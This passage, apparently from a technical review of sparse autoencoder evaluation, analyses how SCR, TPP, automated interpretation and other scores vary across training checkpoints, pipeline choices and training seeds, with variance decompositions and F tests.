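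N also changes which design benefits more from training. Over those 1.4 billion tokens, the Matryoshka SAE's SCR score rises by about 0.10 relative to the BatchTopK SAE's at N = 20, but falls by about 0.04 relative to it at N = 500. Two papers that compare the same designs after different amounts of training could therefore report quite different gaps, even without noise.

Chanin gives no standard errors for the slopes, but they can be estimated roughly. With checkpoints spaced like these, the standard error of a slope per billion tokens is about half the standard deviation of the scatter. Using the reseed noise of the Gemma Scope SAEs as a proxy for that scatter gives a standard error of about 0.005 for SCR at N = 10, so the slopes of −0.065 and −0.033 on the BatchTopK SAEs are far too large to be noise of this kind. For TPP at N = 50, the standard error is 0.011 to 0.013, and the two Matryoshka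 slopes of −0.021 are less than two standard errors from zero. The main evidence for a decline in TPP is that the slope is negative for all four SAEs. Neighbouring checkpoints probably also share some of their errors, which would make the true uncertainty larger.

### Whether a falling score is a faulty score

Chanin treats a rise during training as a basic requirement for a metric, since a score that keeps falling must reflect something other than quality. Similar checks predate the audit. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) measures how steadily language-model benchmark scores improve, using the rank correlation between a model's successive scores and a perfectly rising sequence. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced SCR and TPP and, as a sanity check, tested whether they improved during training.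 On average, both did.

The two results are less contradictory than they look. The 2024 runs lasted only 200 million tokens, and about 85 per cent of the SCR score came in the first 20 million. Chanin's lines start at 100 million. A score that climbs steeply at first and then slowly declines would pass the first check and fail the second. (The earlier SAEs also worked on a different layer and had different designs, so the two curves can't simply be joined.)

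For the same reason, a negative slope doesn't show that an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one, although Chanin draws that conclusion for N = 500. At N = 10, Chanin tested this directly by giving a copy of the narrower Gemma Scope SAE random weights and adjusting it to the same L0. The random copy scored lower than the trained SAE on both SCR (about zero against 0.208) and TPP (0.002 against 0.046). Chanin ran no such control at N = 500.

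The requirement also assumes that more training makes an SAE better at what the metric is meant to measure. There is some evidence for this here, since reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretation and the RAVEL disentangle score improved throughout training on all four SAEs. But reconstruction is expected to improve because training minimises its error, and probing doesn't test whether removing a concept leaves others intact.

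Longer training could make concepts harder to remove. A latent for gender, for example, might split into several narrower ones, so that zeroing ten latents removes less of the concept. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this kind of splitting explains why SCR gets worse in wider SAEs of most designs but not in Matryoshka SAEs, which are built to resist it. The slopes at N = 10 follow the same pattern, with SCR falling for BatchTopK SAEs but not for Matryoshka SAEs. If latents do split this way during training, the fall in SCR could reflect a real fault in the SAE.

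Splitting is a plausible explanation for the SCR slope at small N, but it doesn't explain the other slopes. If it were the whole cause, zeroing 500 latents should remove most of the fragments, yet at N = 500 SCR falls on the Matryoshka SAEs too. At small N, TPP rises over training, whereas splitting would make it fall. One possible explanation, which nobody has tested, is that training concentrates each profession in fewer latents. Zeroing ten then removes more of the profession, while zeroing 500 increasingly affects latents that belong to other professions.

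The change of sign in TPP is stronger evidence against the metric than the fall alone, because this evidence doesn't depend on whether training improves an SAE. If the SAE got better overall, the score at N = 50 is misleading, and if it got worse, the score at N = 10 is misleading. TPP may still measure something real at each setting, but a single TPP score can't measure overall quality.

All these slopes come from one layer of one language model, with one training run per SAE. Other models may well behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues found that the advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on SCR in Gemma-2-2B doesn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents professions and demographics less clearly.

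### Averaging the last checkpoints

A simple remedy for checkpoint noise is to score several late checkpoints and report the average. Heineman and colleagues found that this consistently improved predictions from small language models to large ones. With m checkpoints from one run, independent errors and a new evaluation seed each time, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma_S^2 + \frac{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_E^2}{m}$$

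Averaging checkpoints from one run doesn't reduce training-seed noise, just as repeated scoring of one SAE doesn't, because all the checkpoints come from the same initial weights. If training-seed noise and checkpoint noise each have a standard deviation of 0.010 and evaluation noise is negligible, one checkpoint's score has a standard deviation of 0.0141. Averaging five checkpoints reduces this to 0.0110, and averaging more can't bring it below 0.0100. Averaging one checkpoint from each of two runs with different seeds gives 0.0100.

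Checkpoint noise can still give some indication of which metrics will vary between seeds. Heineman and colleagues trained 20 language models with a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks that varied more between late checkpoints also varied more between runs, with R² values of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. These correlations across benchmarks don't give the size of the training-seed noise for a given level of checkpoint noise, and nobody has shown that the relationship holds for SAEs.

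Averaging checkpoints also misstates the final score if the score is still changing. The last five checkpoints in Chanin's panel run from 1.1 to 1.5 billion tokens, so their average reflects the SAE at about 1.3 billion. For SCR at N = 10 on the BatchTopK SAE with k = 50, the slope alone would put that average 0.013 above the final value, more than the reseed noise of 0.009 that averaging is supposed to reduce. Spacing the checkpoints more closely would reduce this error, but neighbouring checkpoints would then be more alike, so each would add less new information.

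Averaging over checkpoints can also take a lot of compute. Chanin scored 244 checkpoints across this panel and a separate three-seed panel, which took 500 to 650 hours on an H100, or two to three hours each. At that rate, scoring four extra checkpoints with the full set of evaluations takes 8 to 11 hours. Training another SAE on 300 million tokens takes about three hours, and scoring it once takes two to three more. For runs of that length, adding a second training seed takes less time than scoring four extra checkpoints, and it also reduces the noise between seeds, which extra checkpoints can't.

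## Changing the pipeline that scores explanations

An automated interpretation score depends on the evaluation seed and on how a researcher sets up the procedure, for example which texts it uses and which language model writes the descriptions. Two laboratories rarely make all these choices alike. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied them one at a time and concluded that the choices together account for more of the variation in scores than the SAE's architecture does.

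### From activations to a score

SAEBench's automated interpretation benchmark follows a pipeline that Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. The original pipeline records where each latent is active over 10 million tokens of text. A model called the explainer then writes a description of each latent from 40 passages in which that latent is active. A judging model, called the scorer, predicts the latent's activity in other passages, and the score measures how well these predictions match the recorded activations.

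Paulo and colleagues found that using only the passages that activate a latent most strongly produces concise descriptions that miss much of what the latent responds to, while sampling evenly across weak and strong activations can produce descriptions too broad to be useful.

Pipelines differ most in the last step. In simulation scoring, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the true activations a and the predictions â:

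$$r = \frac{\sum (a - \bar{a})(\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum (a - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum (\hat{a} - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

Perfect predictions score 1 and useless ones score 0 on average.

Detection only requires the scorer to identify which passages activate the latent. SAEBench uses this method. Van der Ben and colleagues use the ten passages that activate the latent most strongly and ten random ones on which it is inactive. With yes-or-no answers, their score is the average of the share of active passages accepted and the share of inactive passages rejected. A scorer that accepts six of the ten active passages and rejects nine of the ten inactive ones gets (0.6 + 0.9)/2, or 0.75. Random guessing gets 0.5 on average.

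Fuzzing works on single tokens. The benchmark marks some tokens in each passage, sometimes deliberately the wrong ones, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description.

Purity measures whether strong activations occur only on the described concept. The scorer labels each passage as clearly, partly or not at all about the concept. The benchmark drops the partial cases and sorts the rest from strongest to weakest activation. For each passage about the concept, it computes the share of passages from the top of the list through that one that are about the concept. Purity is the average of these shares. If only the first and third passages are about the concept, purity is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83.

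### How stable the scores of single latents are

Van der Ben and colleagues used a BatchTopK SAE from SAEBench for Pythia-160M and one they trained themselves for Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model. They aimed for about 250 active latents in each experiment and always used Google's Gemini Flash as the scorer. They compared four corpora (the Pile, the web-text collection C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code), five random draws of ten passages from each latent's strongest 100, and two explainers (Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini). They also compared each description with three paraphrases of it.

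Their main measure is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between latents:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{between}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{within}}^2}$$

Suppose the latents' long-run scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, and any one latent's score has a standard deviation of 0.05 across draws. The ICC is then 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²), or 0.8. Van der Ben and colleagues call values below 0.5 poor and values of at least 0.75 good. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when the true value is near zero. Each table cell gives the value for Pythia, then for Apertus.

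| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description hardly changes which latents do well on detection, but drawing different passages changes it almost completely. Similar descriptions can get very different simulation scores. One Pythia latent received nearly the same description in all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments, but its simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. Its detection score was 0.65 every time.

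The second measure compares the k best latents under one condition with the k best under another. Their Jaccard overlap is the number of latents in both lists divided by the number in at least one. With N latents, random lists have an overlap of about k/(2N − k). The paper divides the observed overlap by this chance value and calls the ratio lift. For detection on Pythia with k = 10, paraphrasing gives a lift of 43, which means that two top-ten lists share about nine latents. Across draws the lift is 2.1, or roughly one shared latent, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. On Apertus it is 1.0, which is chance level.

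These numbers are bad news for anyone who picks out individual latents by their scores, but much of the instability may come from how little text each score rests on. With 20 passages, a detection score moves in steps of 0.05, and the latents' scores in a single draw have a standard deviation of only 0.05 to 0.06. One changed answer can move a latent a long way up or down the list, and many latents must be tied. If draws are independent, averaging m of them raises the ICC to

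$$\text{ICC}_m = \frac{m \cdot \text{ICC}}{1 + (m-1)\,\text{ICC}}$$

It would take about 14 draws to reach 0.75 for detection on Pythia, and about 40 on Apertus.

Simulation may have the same problem. The paper describes it as a score over tokens, but the prompt in its appendix specifies one number per passage. If the code follows the prompt, each correlation is computed from perhaps ten or twenty pairs of numbers. Chance alone would then give it a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 when the true correlation is low, which is about the same as in the published scores.

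Fuzzing has low values throughout, and van der Ben and colleagues advise against relying on it alone. But its average scores lie between 0.51 and 0.57, so their scorer barely beat guessing and there was little for a ranking to reproduce. Fuzzing scores elsewhere are much higher, though they don't always reflect good explanations. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 GPT-2 latents on the website Neuronpedia, where language-model scorers average 0.838. A rule that never reads the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scores 0.979. (Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. If the marks on inactive passages were placed at random instead, the rule would still score 0.880.) SAEBench shows its passages without marks, so this shortcut doesn't exist there.

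### Pipeline choices and architecture

To compare the pipeline with the SAE itself, van der Ben and colleagues also scored a ReLU, a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE for each language model. They then split the variance of each score by source. The shares below are percentages, again for Pythia and then Apertus. (The paper's main text quotes slightly different figures from its appendix, which the table follows.)

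| Metric | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 38 / 39 | 50 / 47 | 5 / 5 | 4 / 5 | 2 / 3 |
| Detection | 60 / 46 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 13 | 1 / 15 |
| Fuzzing | 48 / 29 | 11 / 8 | 11 / 6 | 29 / 57 | 0 / 0 |
| Purity | 24 / 23 | 63 / 62 | 7 / 9 | 7 / 5 | 0 / 1 |

They also report Cohen's d, the difference between two architectures' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of scores across latents. The largest effect on Pythia is −0.44, for Matryoshka against ReLU on simulation. For the same pair, d is −0.10 on purity and 0.01 on fuzzing, so whether a researcher finds a difference could depend on the choice of metric.

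The corpus share is hard to interpret, because a latent that scores differently on another corpus may really behave differently there. For example, the explainer described one Pythia latent in terms of bacteria and diseases on three of the corpora, but in terms of computer viruses on GitHub code. Van der Ben and colleagues accept this, but note that specialisation can't easily explain disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of web text. The top-ten lists for simulation on those two corpora overlap no more than expected by chance.

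The architecture share is much less certain than the table suggests. It rests on three SAEs per language model, each trained once, and these differ in sparsity and training length as well as design. On Apertus the ReLU SAE has about 6 per cent of its latents active on a token, against 0.24 per cent for BatchTopK, and training ranged from 140,000 to 300,000 steps. Even without these confounds, a standard deviation estimated from three values has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about half to six times the estimate.

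A more basic difficulty is that a latent in one SAE has no counterpart in another, so architecture can only show up as a difference between averages or distributions. The shares of variance attributed to the pipeline, however, appear to include every change in a single latent's score. If we instead compute the variances for detection on Pythia from the published mean scores alone, architecture accounts for about a third of the total rather than 1 per cent.

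On Apertus, the mean detection score changed by only 0.005 across draws, 0.006 between explainers and 0.005 across paraphrases, but by 0.08 between architectures. The architecture gap gives a Cohen's d of about 0.7, although the paper describes all the effects on Apertus as small. I would not yet credit BatchTopK with the gap, because the same SAE averaged 0.70 in the architecture experiment and 0.62 in the explainer experiment, about as large a difference. One possible reason is that only 130 of the 244 Apertus latents with any active passage in the Pile had the full ten passages, so the mix of latents may have differed between experiments.

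The data therefore show that pipeline choices can easily change which latents look interpretable and make scores from different papers hard to compare. This conclusion is narrower than the paper's headline, because the data don't show that architecture matters less than the pipeline when one laboratory keeps every setting fixed and compares average scores.

### Averages over many latents

SAEBench reports such an average, over 1,000 latents, and Chanin found a reseed CV of just 0.5 per cent for it on the wider Gemma SAE. This is compatible with very unstable scores for single latents. If the errors of different latents are independent, the standard deviation of an average over n latents is

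$$\sigma_{\text{mean}} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{latent}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard deviation of 0.004 for the average corresponds to 0.004 × √1000, or about 0.13, for a single randomly chosen latent. That is a CV of 15 per cent. Since SAEBench tests each latent on 14 passages, one answer is worth 0.07, and 0.13 is about two answers. (This figure includes real differences between latents, because each run drew a new sample.)

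Chanin's shorter runs, with 200 latents on the narrower Gemma SAE, are a rough check on the formula. It predicts a standard deviation of 0.003 × √5, or about 0.007, and Chanin measured 0.010. Three more runs on a copy of the SAE with a shuffled decoder, which doesn't change the latents' activations, gave a standard deviation of 0.005.

Small samples of latents are common. *C2R* (2026), which proposes a training penalty against feature splitting, scores 128 latents per SAE and finds no significant effect on interpretability. If the noise is similar to that in Chanin's runs, the gap between two 128-latent averages would have a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016, so the test could easily miss a real difference of 0.02.

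The square-root rule fails when a change moves all latents in the same direction. The full variance of the average is

$$\text{Var}(\text{mean}) = \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{latent}}^2}{n}$$

and a larger n reduces only the second term. Van der Ben and colleagues describe mean scores as stable across most conditions, but their simulation scores are a striking exception. The five draws gave means of 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia. With 239 latents, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of about 0.02 between these means, and the actual one is 0.24.

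On Apertus the same five draws gave 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13, nearly the same sequence despite a different SAE and language model. Independent noise would be unlikely to produce this pattern twice. Perhaps each draw's seed picked the same positions from every latent's list of 100 passages, so that all latents got a similar mix of strong and weak examples in a similar order. The shared shift also lowers the ICC. By a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, removing it would raise the ICC for simulation only to about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus, so the scores of single latents would still be unreliable.

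Other changes to the pipeline can also shift the level of scores without completely reordering the latents. Chen scored 49 GPT-2 latents by simulation, first on Neuronpedia's stored snippets and then on passages cut from ordinary text at random positions. The average fell from 0.478 to 0.331, but the rank correlation between the two sets was 0.73. The passages also differed in length, so the cropping may not explain the whole drop. Changing the scorer, which van der Ben and colleagues held fixed, may have a similar effect. When *C2R* replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the judge, the two sets of scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the training method. A constant shift between two judges doesn't affect the correlation, so their average scores could still differ even at 0.94.

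### Fixed or random latents

One way to reduce the noise in an average is to score the same latents every time. Chanin tried this with 1,000 latents on each of the four public SAEs, using five runs with a fixed sample and five with a new random sample each time:

| SAE | Mean, random | Mean, fixed | SD, random | SD, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 65k latents | 0.839 | 0.846 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
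| Gemma-2-2B, 16k latents | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| GPT-2 small, 32k latents | 0.868 | 0.867 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 32k latents | 0.860 | 0.858 | 0.004 | 0.003 |

The variance with random latents should equal the variance with fixed latents plus the variance from choosing them. On that basis, the choice accounts for 75 per cent of the variance on the wider Gemma SAE and none on the narrower one, but five runs are too few to establish that difference. With four degrees of freedom on each side, one standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the largest ratio in the table is 2. Pooling all four SAEs gives a ratio of 1.4, still below the 1.7 or so needed. Fixing the latents probably helps, since it removes one source of randomness, but these runs are too few to measure by how much.

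As with a fixed seed, though, a fixed sample of latents has the same error in every run. On the two Gemma SAEs, the fixed latents scored 0.007 and 0.009 higher on average than the random ones, more than the standard deviation of a single run. This is harmless when a researcher rescores one SAE to check a new judge or prompt, but it can favour either SAE in a comparison of two. Scoring a larger random sample of latents from each SAE reduces this error.

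### A stability check and a reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose that researchers test their own pipeline before they interpret a difference between SAEs. The researcher picks one factor, by default the random draw of passages, runs the evaluation several times with only that factor changed, and computes the ICC and the top-k lift. The pipeline fails the check if the ICC is below 0.5 or the lift is below 2. Their five draws took about 6,000 language model calls and six hours on Pythia, and about 4,000 calls and four hours on Apertus.

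Their reporting checklist has five entries: the corpus, with its size and domain; the number of active passages and how the researcher selected them; the number of independent draws; the explainer's name and version; and at least one of the two stability measures. It should also include the scorer's name and version, the number of latents, and the number of test passages per latent. A reader needs the last two to estimate the noise in the average.

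Both thresholds apply to single latents, so the check suits someone choosing latents to study or steer with. For comparing whole SAEs, the standard deviation of the mean score across draws is more relevant, and it can be calculated from the same runs. On Apertus, detection fails the check badly, with an ICC of 0.07, but its mean score has a standard deviation of only 0.002 across draws. The mean simulation score on the same SAE has a standard deviation of 0.21.

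## Retraining the same design from new seeds

To measure training-seed noise, a researcher has to train the same design with several seeds and score every copy. Chanin did this for four closely related Matryoshka SAE variants, with three seeds each. On 22 of the experiment's 34 scores, the variance between seeds of the same variant was larger than the variance between the four variants' averages.

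### Four variants, three seeds

All twelve SAEs have 32,768 latents and k = 100, and Chanin trained them on 300 million tokens for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They are Matryoshka SAEs, which have nested groups of latents whose sizes normally stay fixed throughout training. Here the training code draws n new group sizes at every step, log-uniformly between 64 latents and the full width, and adds the full dictionary as one more group. The variants differ in n, which is 1, 2, 3 or 4.

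A larger n slows training but covers the range of sizes more evenly at each step. Chanin adopted the scheme to mirror Gemma Scope 2, a newer Google collection of SAEs. Many papers test a change about this large, varying one hyperparameter and holding everything else constant.

Chanin scored the SAEs every 30 million tokens and dropped the checkpoints before 60 million, which leaves nine per run and 108 scores per metric. (The paper's main text mentions ten checkpoints, but 108 scores from twelve runs makes nine.)

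### Splitting the variance

Let x be the score of variant v, trained from seed s, at checkpoint t. A bar over x means an average over whichever subscripts are missing. Chanin computes three components for each metric:

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \text{Var}_v(\bar{x}_v)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \text{mean}_v\big[\text{Var}_s(\bar{x}_{v,s})\big]$$

$$V_{\text{checkpoint}} = \text{mean}_{v,s}\big[\text{Var}_t(x_{v,s,t})\big]$$

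V_variant is the variance of the four variants' overall averages. For V_seed, each run's nine scores first become one average. The formula then takes the variance of the three run averages within each variant, and averages the four results. V_checkpoint is the variance among the nine scores of a single run, averaged over all twelve runs. Dividing each component by the sum of the three gives its variance share:

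| Metric | Variant | Checkpoint | Seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 0.27 | 0.65 | 0.08 |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.25 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.71 |

In ordinary sparse probing at k = 1, the seed accounts for 71 per cent of the variance and the variant for only 5 per cent, whereas in sae-probes at k = 1 the variant accounts for more than three times as much variance as the seed.

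V_checkpoint includes any steady improvement during training, so the checkpoint share isn't all noise. If the nine scores in a run scattered independently, their average would have a ninth of their variance, which would show up in V_seed. For reconstruction error, the seed share would then be 0.61/9, or about 0.07. The actual share rounds to zero, so nearly all the movement between checkpoints must be improvement common to every run. For TPP at N = 10, the same calculation gives 0.77/9, or 0.09, which could explain about two thirds of the seed share of 0.13. The large seed shares of SCR and ordinary sparse probing can't come from independent scatter between checkpoints.

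These shares allow a rough correction of the signal-to-noise ratios from Chanin's single-seed comparison of BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, which count luck in training as signal. Ordinary sparse probing at k = 1 had a ratio of 4.2, so the variance between the SAEs' means was 17.6 (4.2²) times the checkpoint variance. In the three-seed panel, seed variance is about 2.8 times checkpoint variance. If the same holds for the longer runs, only 14.8 of the 17.6 reflects the designs, and the noise variance when comparing single runs is 3.8 (1 + 2.8). The corrected ratio is √(14.8/3.8), or about 2.0, which lowers the chance of ranking two SAEs correctly from 93 to 85 per cent. The chance falls from just over 90 per cent to about 80 for SCR at N = 20, and hardly changes for sae-probes at k = 1.

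### Winners and rankings on each seed

Chanin also picked the best variant separately for each seed. The last column below shows how many of the 34 metrics would fall into each row on average if every seed picked its winner at random:

| Different winners across three seeds | Metrics | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 2.1 |
| Two | 16 | 19.1 |
| Three | 9 | 12.8 |

Nine metrics, including SCR and TPP at N = 10 and sparse probing at k = 1, have a different winner on each of the three seeds. With four variants, chance alone would produce three different winners with probability (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 0.375, so nine such metrics is fewer than we would expect by chance. Chanin makes the same point and treats the count only as an illustration. The nine metrics with the same winner on every seed are more informative, since chance would produce only about two.

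Complete rankings contain more information than winners. Spearman's rank correlation ρ compares two orderings. For four variants it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum d^2}{10}$$

where d is the difference between a variant's positions in the two orderings. Identical orderings give 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.8, and unrelated orderings average zero. Chanin averages ρ over the three pairs of seeds.

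Reconstruction error has an average rank correlation of 1 between seeds, with n = 1 best and n = 4 worst on every seed. Three random orderings would all agree only once in 576 times, and would average 0.73 or higher about 3 per cent of the time. Both sae-probes scores average 0.67, which random orderings match or exceed about 5.4 per cent of the time, just missing the usual 5 per cent level. RAVEL disentangle averages 0.20. SCR's average is negative at all seven values of N, but slightly more than half of random sets of orderings also give a negative average, so these results show only that SCR has no consistent order.

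### Testing the 0.20 threshold

Chanin counts a variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a metric distinguishes the variants. Seven of the 34 metrics pass: sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, RAVEL disentangle, and four that the paper groups as reconstruction metrics. Three of those four (mean squared error, explained variance and cosine similarity) measure much the same thing, and the fourth is the share of latents that ever activate.

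The threshold comes from a simulation. Chanin filled the panel with 108 independent random numbers, repeated this 5,000 times, and found a variant share above 0.20 in fewer than one trial in a thousand. But the nine checkpoints of a real run share their initial weights, so a lucky initialization can raise all of their scores together, which the simulation doesn't model.

Consider the opposite extreme, where the variants are equally good and the checkpoints within a run don't differ, but the runs vary with variance σ² between seeds. An average of three runs then has variance σ²/3, so the expected variant share is roughly

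$$\frac{\sigma^2/3}{\sigma^2/3 + \sigma^2} = 0.25$$

A metric that cannot distinguish the variants would pass the 0.20 threshold in about 55 per cent of such panels. Most real metrics fall between the two extremes. With seed and checkpoint noise in the proportions seen for RAVEL disentangle, equally good variants would pass in about one panel in ten, a hundred times the rate in the simulation.

A standard analysis of variance avoids this problem by comparing the variants with the seed noise directly:

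$$F = \frac{3\,V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{seed}}}$$

The 3 in the formula is the number of seeds. If the variants are equally good, the numerator and denominator both estimate the variance between runs, so F should be around 1. With four variants and three runs each, F then has 3 and 8 degrees of freedom and exceeds 4.07 only 5 per cent of the time, provided the run averages are normally distributed. Improvement that all runs share doesn't affect F, because the formula uses only run averages.

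Chanin doesn't report F, but the published shares are enough to calculate it. They have only two decimals, so the table includes the range that rounding allows:

| Metric | F | Range from rounding | Average ρ between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | over 230 | – | 1.00 |
| TPP, N = 500 | 15 | 9 to 33 | 0.87 |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 10.1 | 9.4 to 11.0 | 0.67 |
| KL divergence | 9.0 | 7.7 to 10.7 | 0.87 |
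| sae-probes, k = 5 | 8.3 | 7.7 to 9.0 | 0.67 |
| TPP, N = 2 | 6.4 | 5.8 to 7.0 | 0.73 |
| Automated interpretation | 4.4 | 4.0 to 4.7 | 0.67 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.9 | 2.8 to 3.0 | 0.20 |
| TPP, N = 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 to 2.5 | −0.20 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.20 |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.33 |

(KL divergence measures how far the language model's next-token predictions shift when the reconstruction replaces the original activation.)

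The F test confirms the result for reconstruction and for sae-probes at k = 1 and 5, but not for RAVEL disentangle, whose rankings also disagree between seeds. KL divergence and TPP at N = 2 and N = 500 pass the F test although their variant shares are below 0.20. For TPP at N = 500, the variant share is 0.05 because 94 per cent of the variance lies between checkpoints. The seed share is 0.01, so most of this variance must be the same drift in every run. Metrics that change a lot during training can therefore have a low variant share even when they rank the variants consistently.

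The TPP score at N = 500 falls during training, and n = 1 scores highest on every seed because its score falls least. A high F therefore doesn't make TPP at N = 500 a good measure of quality.

Chanin also doesn't say whether the divisor in the variances is the number of values or one less. In the simulation, the variant share was above 0.05 in about 21 per cent of trials and above 0.10 in about 2 per cent. Dividing by one less should give about 20 and 2 per cent, and dividing by the full number about 15 and 1 per cent. The formula for F assumes one less, which fits better. If the paper used the full number, every F in the table should be a ninth smaller, and only automated interpretation, which is already borderline, would fall below 4.07.

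Testing 34 metrics is a more serious problem, because on average 1.7 of them should pass at the 5 per cent level by chance. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, raises the critical value to about 14. Only the four reconstruction metrics clearly exceed that. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is designed to keep false findings to 5 per cent of the findings reported. It retains eight metrics: the same four, both sae-probes scores, KL divergence and TPP at N = 500.

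The result for sae-probes is also less consistent across values of k than it appears in the table. F is 10.1 at k = 1 and 8.3 at k = 5, but only 1.3 at k = 2, although the three scores use the same tasks. A real difference between the variants would be unlikely to vanish at k = 2 and then return, so the seed variances are probably imprecise. With eight degrees of freedom, the true variance can be anywhere from 0.46 to 3.7 times the estimate. The evidence that sae-probes can separate these variants is good but not conclusive.

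Reusing seeds 0, 1 and 2 for every variant can also bias F in the other direction, making it too small. If seed 1 gives good initial weights, it may raise the scores of all four variants. This shift cancels when we compare variants trained from the same seed, but it adds to V_seed as if it were noise. RAVEL isolation may be an example, with an F of 1.5 even though n = 1 scores best on every seed and the average ρ is 0.67. Shared seeds can't be hiding a consistent order in SCR, however, because a shift common to all variants doesn't change their order within a seed, and the SCR rankings still disagree between seeds.

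### Are the variants equally good?

The four variants may produce equally good SAEs, in which case a low variant share is correct and not a flaw in the metric. The variants have the same width, value of k and training set, and increasing n was meant mainly to make the sampling of group sizes less erratic.

The variants rank in a stable order on reconstruction, so they aren't interchangeable, and the differences between them aren't tiny. The standard deviation between their average reconstruction errors is about 0.8 times that between checkpoints of a single run from 60 million to 300 million tokens.

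But the training loss would probably cause a difference in reconstruction whether or not quality changes. With n = 1, the reconstruction error of the full dictionary is one of two terms in the loss. With n = 4, it is one of five, so training puts relatively less weight on it, and the full dictionary should reconstruct slightly worse. On all three seeds, reconstruction is worse with n = 4 than with n = 1.

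Worse reconstruction may even come with better features. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced Matryoshka SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* to stop general features from splitting in large dictionaries. According to the post *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*, these SAEs have a worse reconstruction loss than BatchTopK SAEs but preserve the language model's predictions about equally well. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that they do well on concept detection and disentanglement despite scoring worse on the traditional metrics. *Feature Hedging* (2025) attributes a fault in SAEs that have fewer latents than the model has features to the reconstruction loss itself. Such SAEs merge features that tend to occur together because this reduces their error.

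These arguments leave open whether n = 4 is better than n = 1, worse or equally good, and the metrics don't settle it. The n = 1 variant scores best on all four reconstruction metrics, while n = 2 scores best on sae-probes at k = 5 with every seed. When Chanin compared the metrics' rankings on seed 0, the average rank correlation was only 0.08, against 0.44 for the more varied BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. The metrics would disagree like this if the variants were equally good, if the metrics were noisy, or if they measured different aspects of quality.

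A low F also doesn't rule out sizeable differences between variants. For SCR at N = 10, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit on the true standard deviation between variants is 1.2 times that between run averages. The panel therefore can't show that SCR fails to detect real differences. It does show that a researcher who trained each variant once and reported SCR would have named a winner that depended on the seed, whether or not one variant is actually better.

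To separate an insensitive metric from equally good variants, the panel would need SAEs that differ in quality by a known amount.

### Other studies with several seeds

Several other papers from 2026 train SAEs from more than one seed, but mostly to compare the learned features. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) trains SAEs on image models from five seeds and matches features between SAEs. It uses separate seeds for the random draws in its measurements.

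Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, report reconstruction over several seeds as well as feature matching. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from five seeds at each of four strengths of a penalty on large latent activations. The unexplained share of variance fell only from 0.1394 with no penalty to 0.1387 with the strongest. These figures exclude one dominant direction that accounts for most of the variance in GPT-2's activations and that SAEs reconstruct almost perfectly. In another experiment, with ten seeds, the median unexplained share rose from 0.149 to 0.165 when they initialized one latent along that direction.

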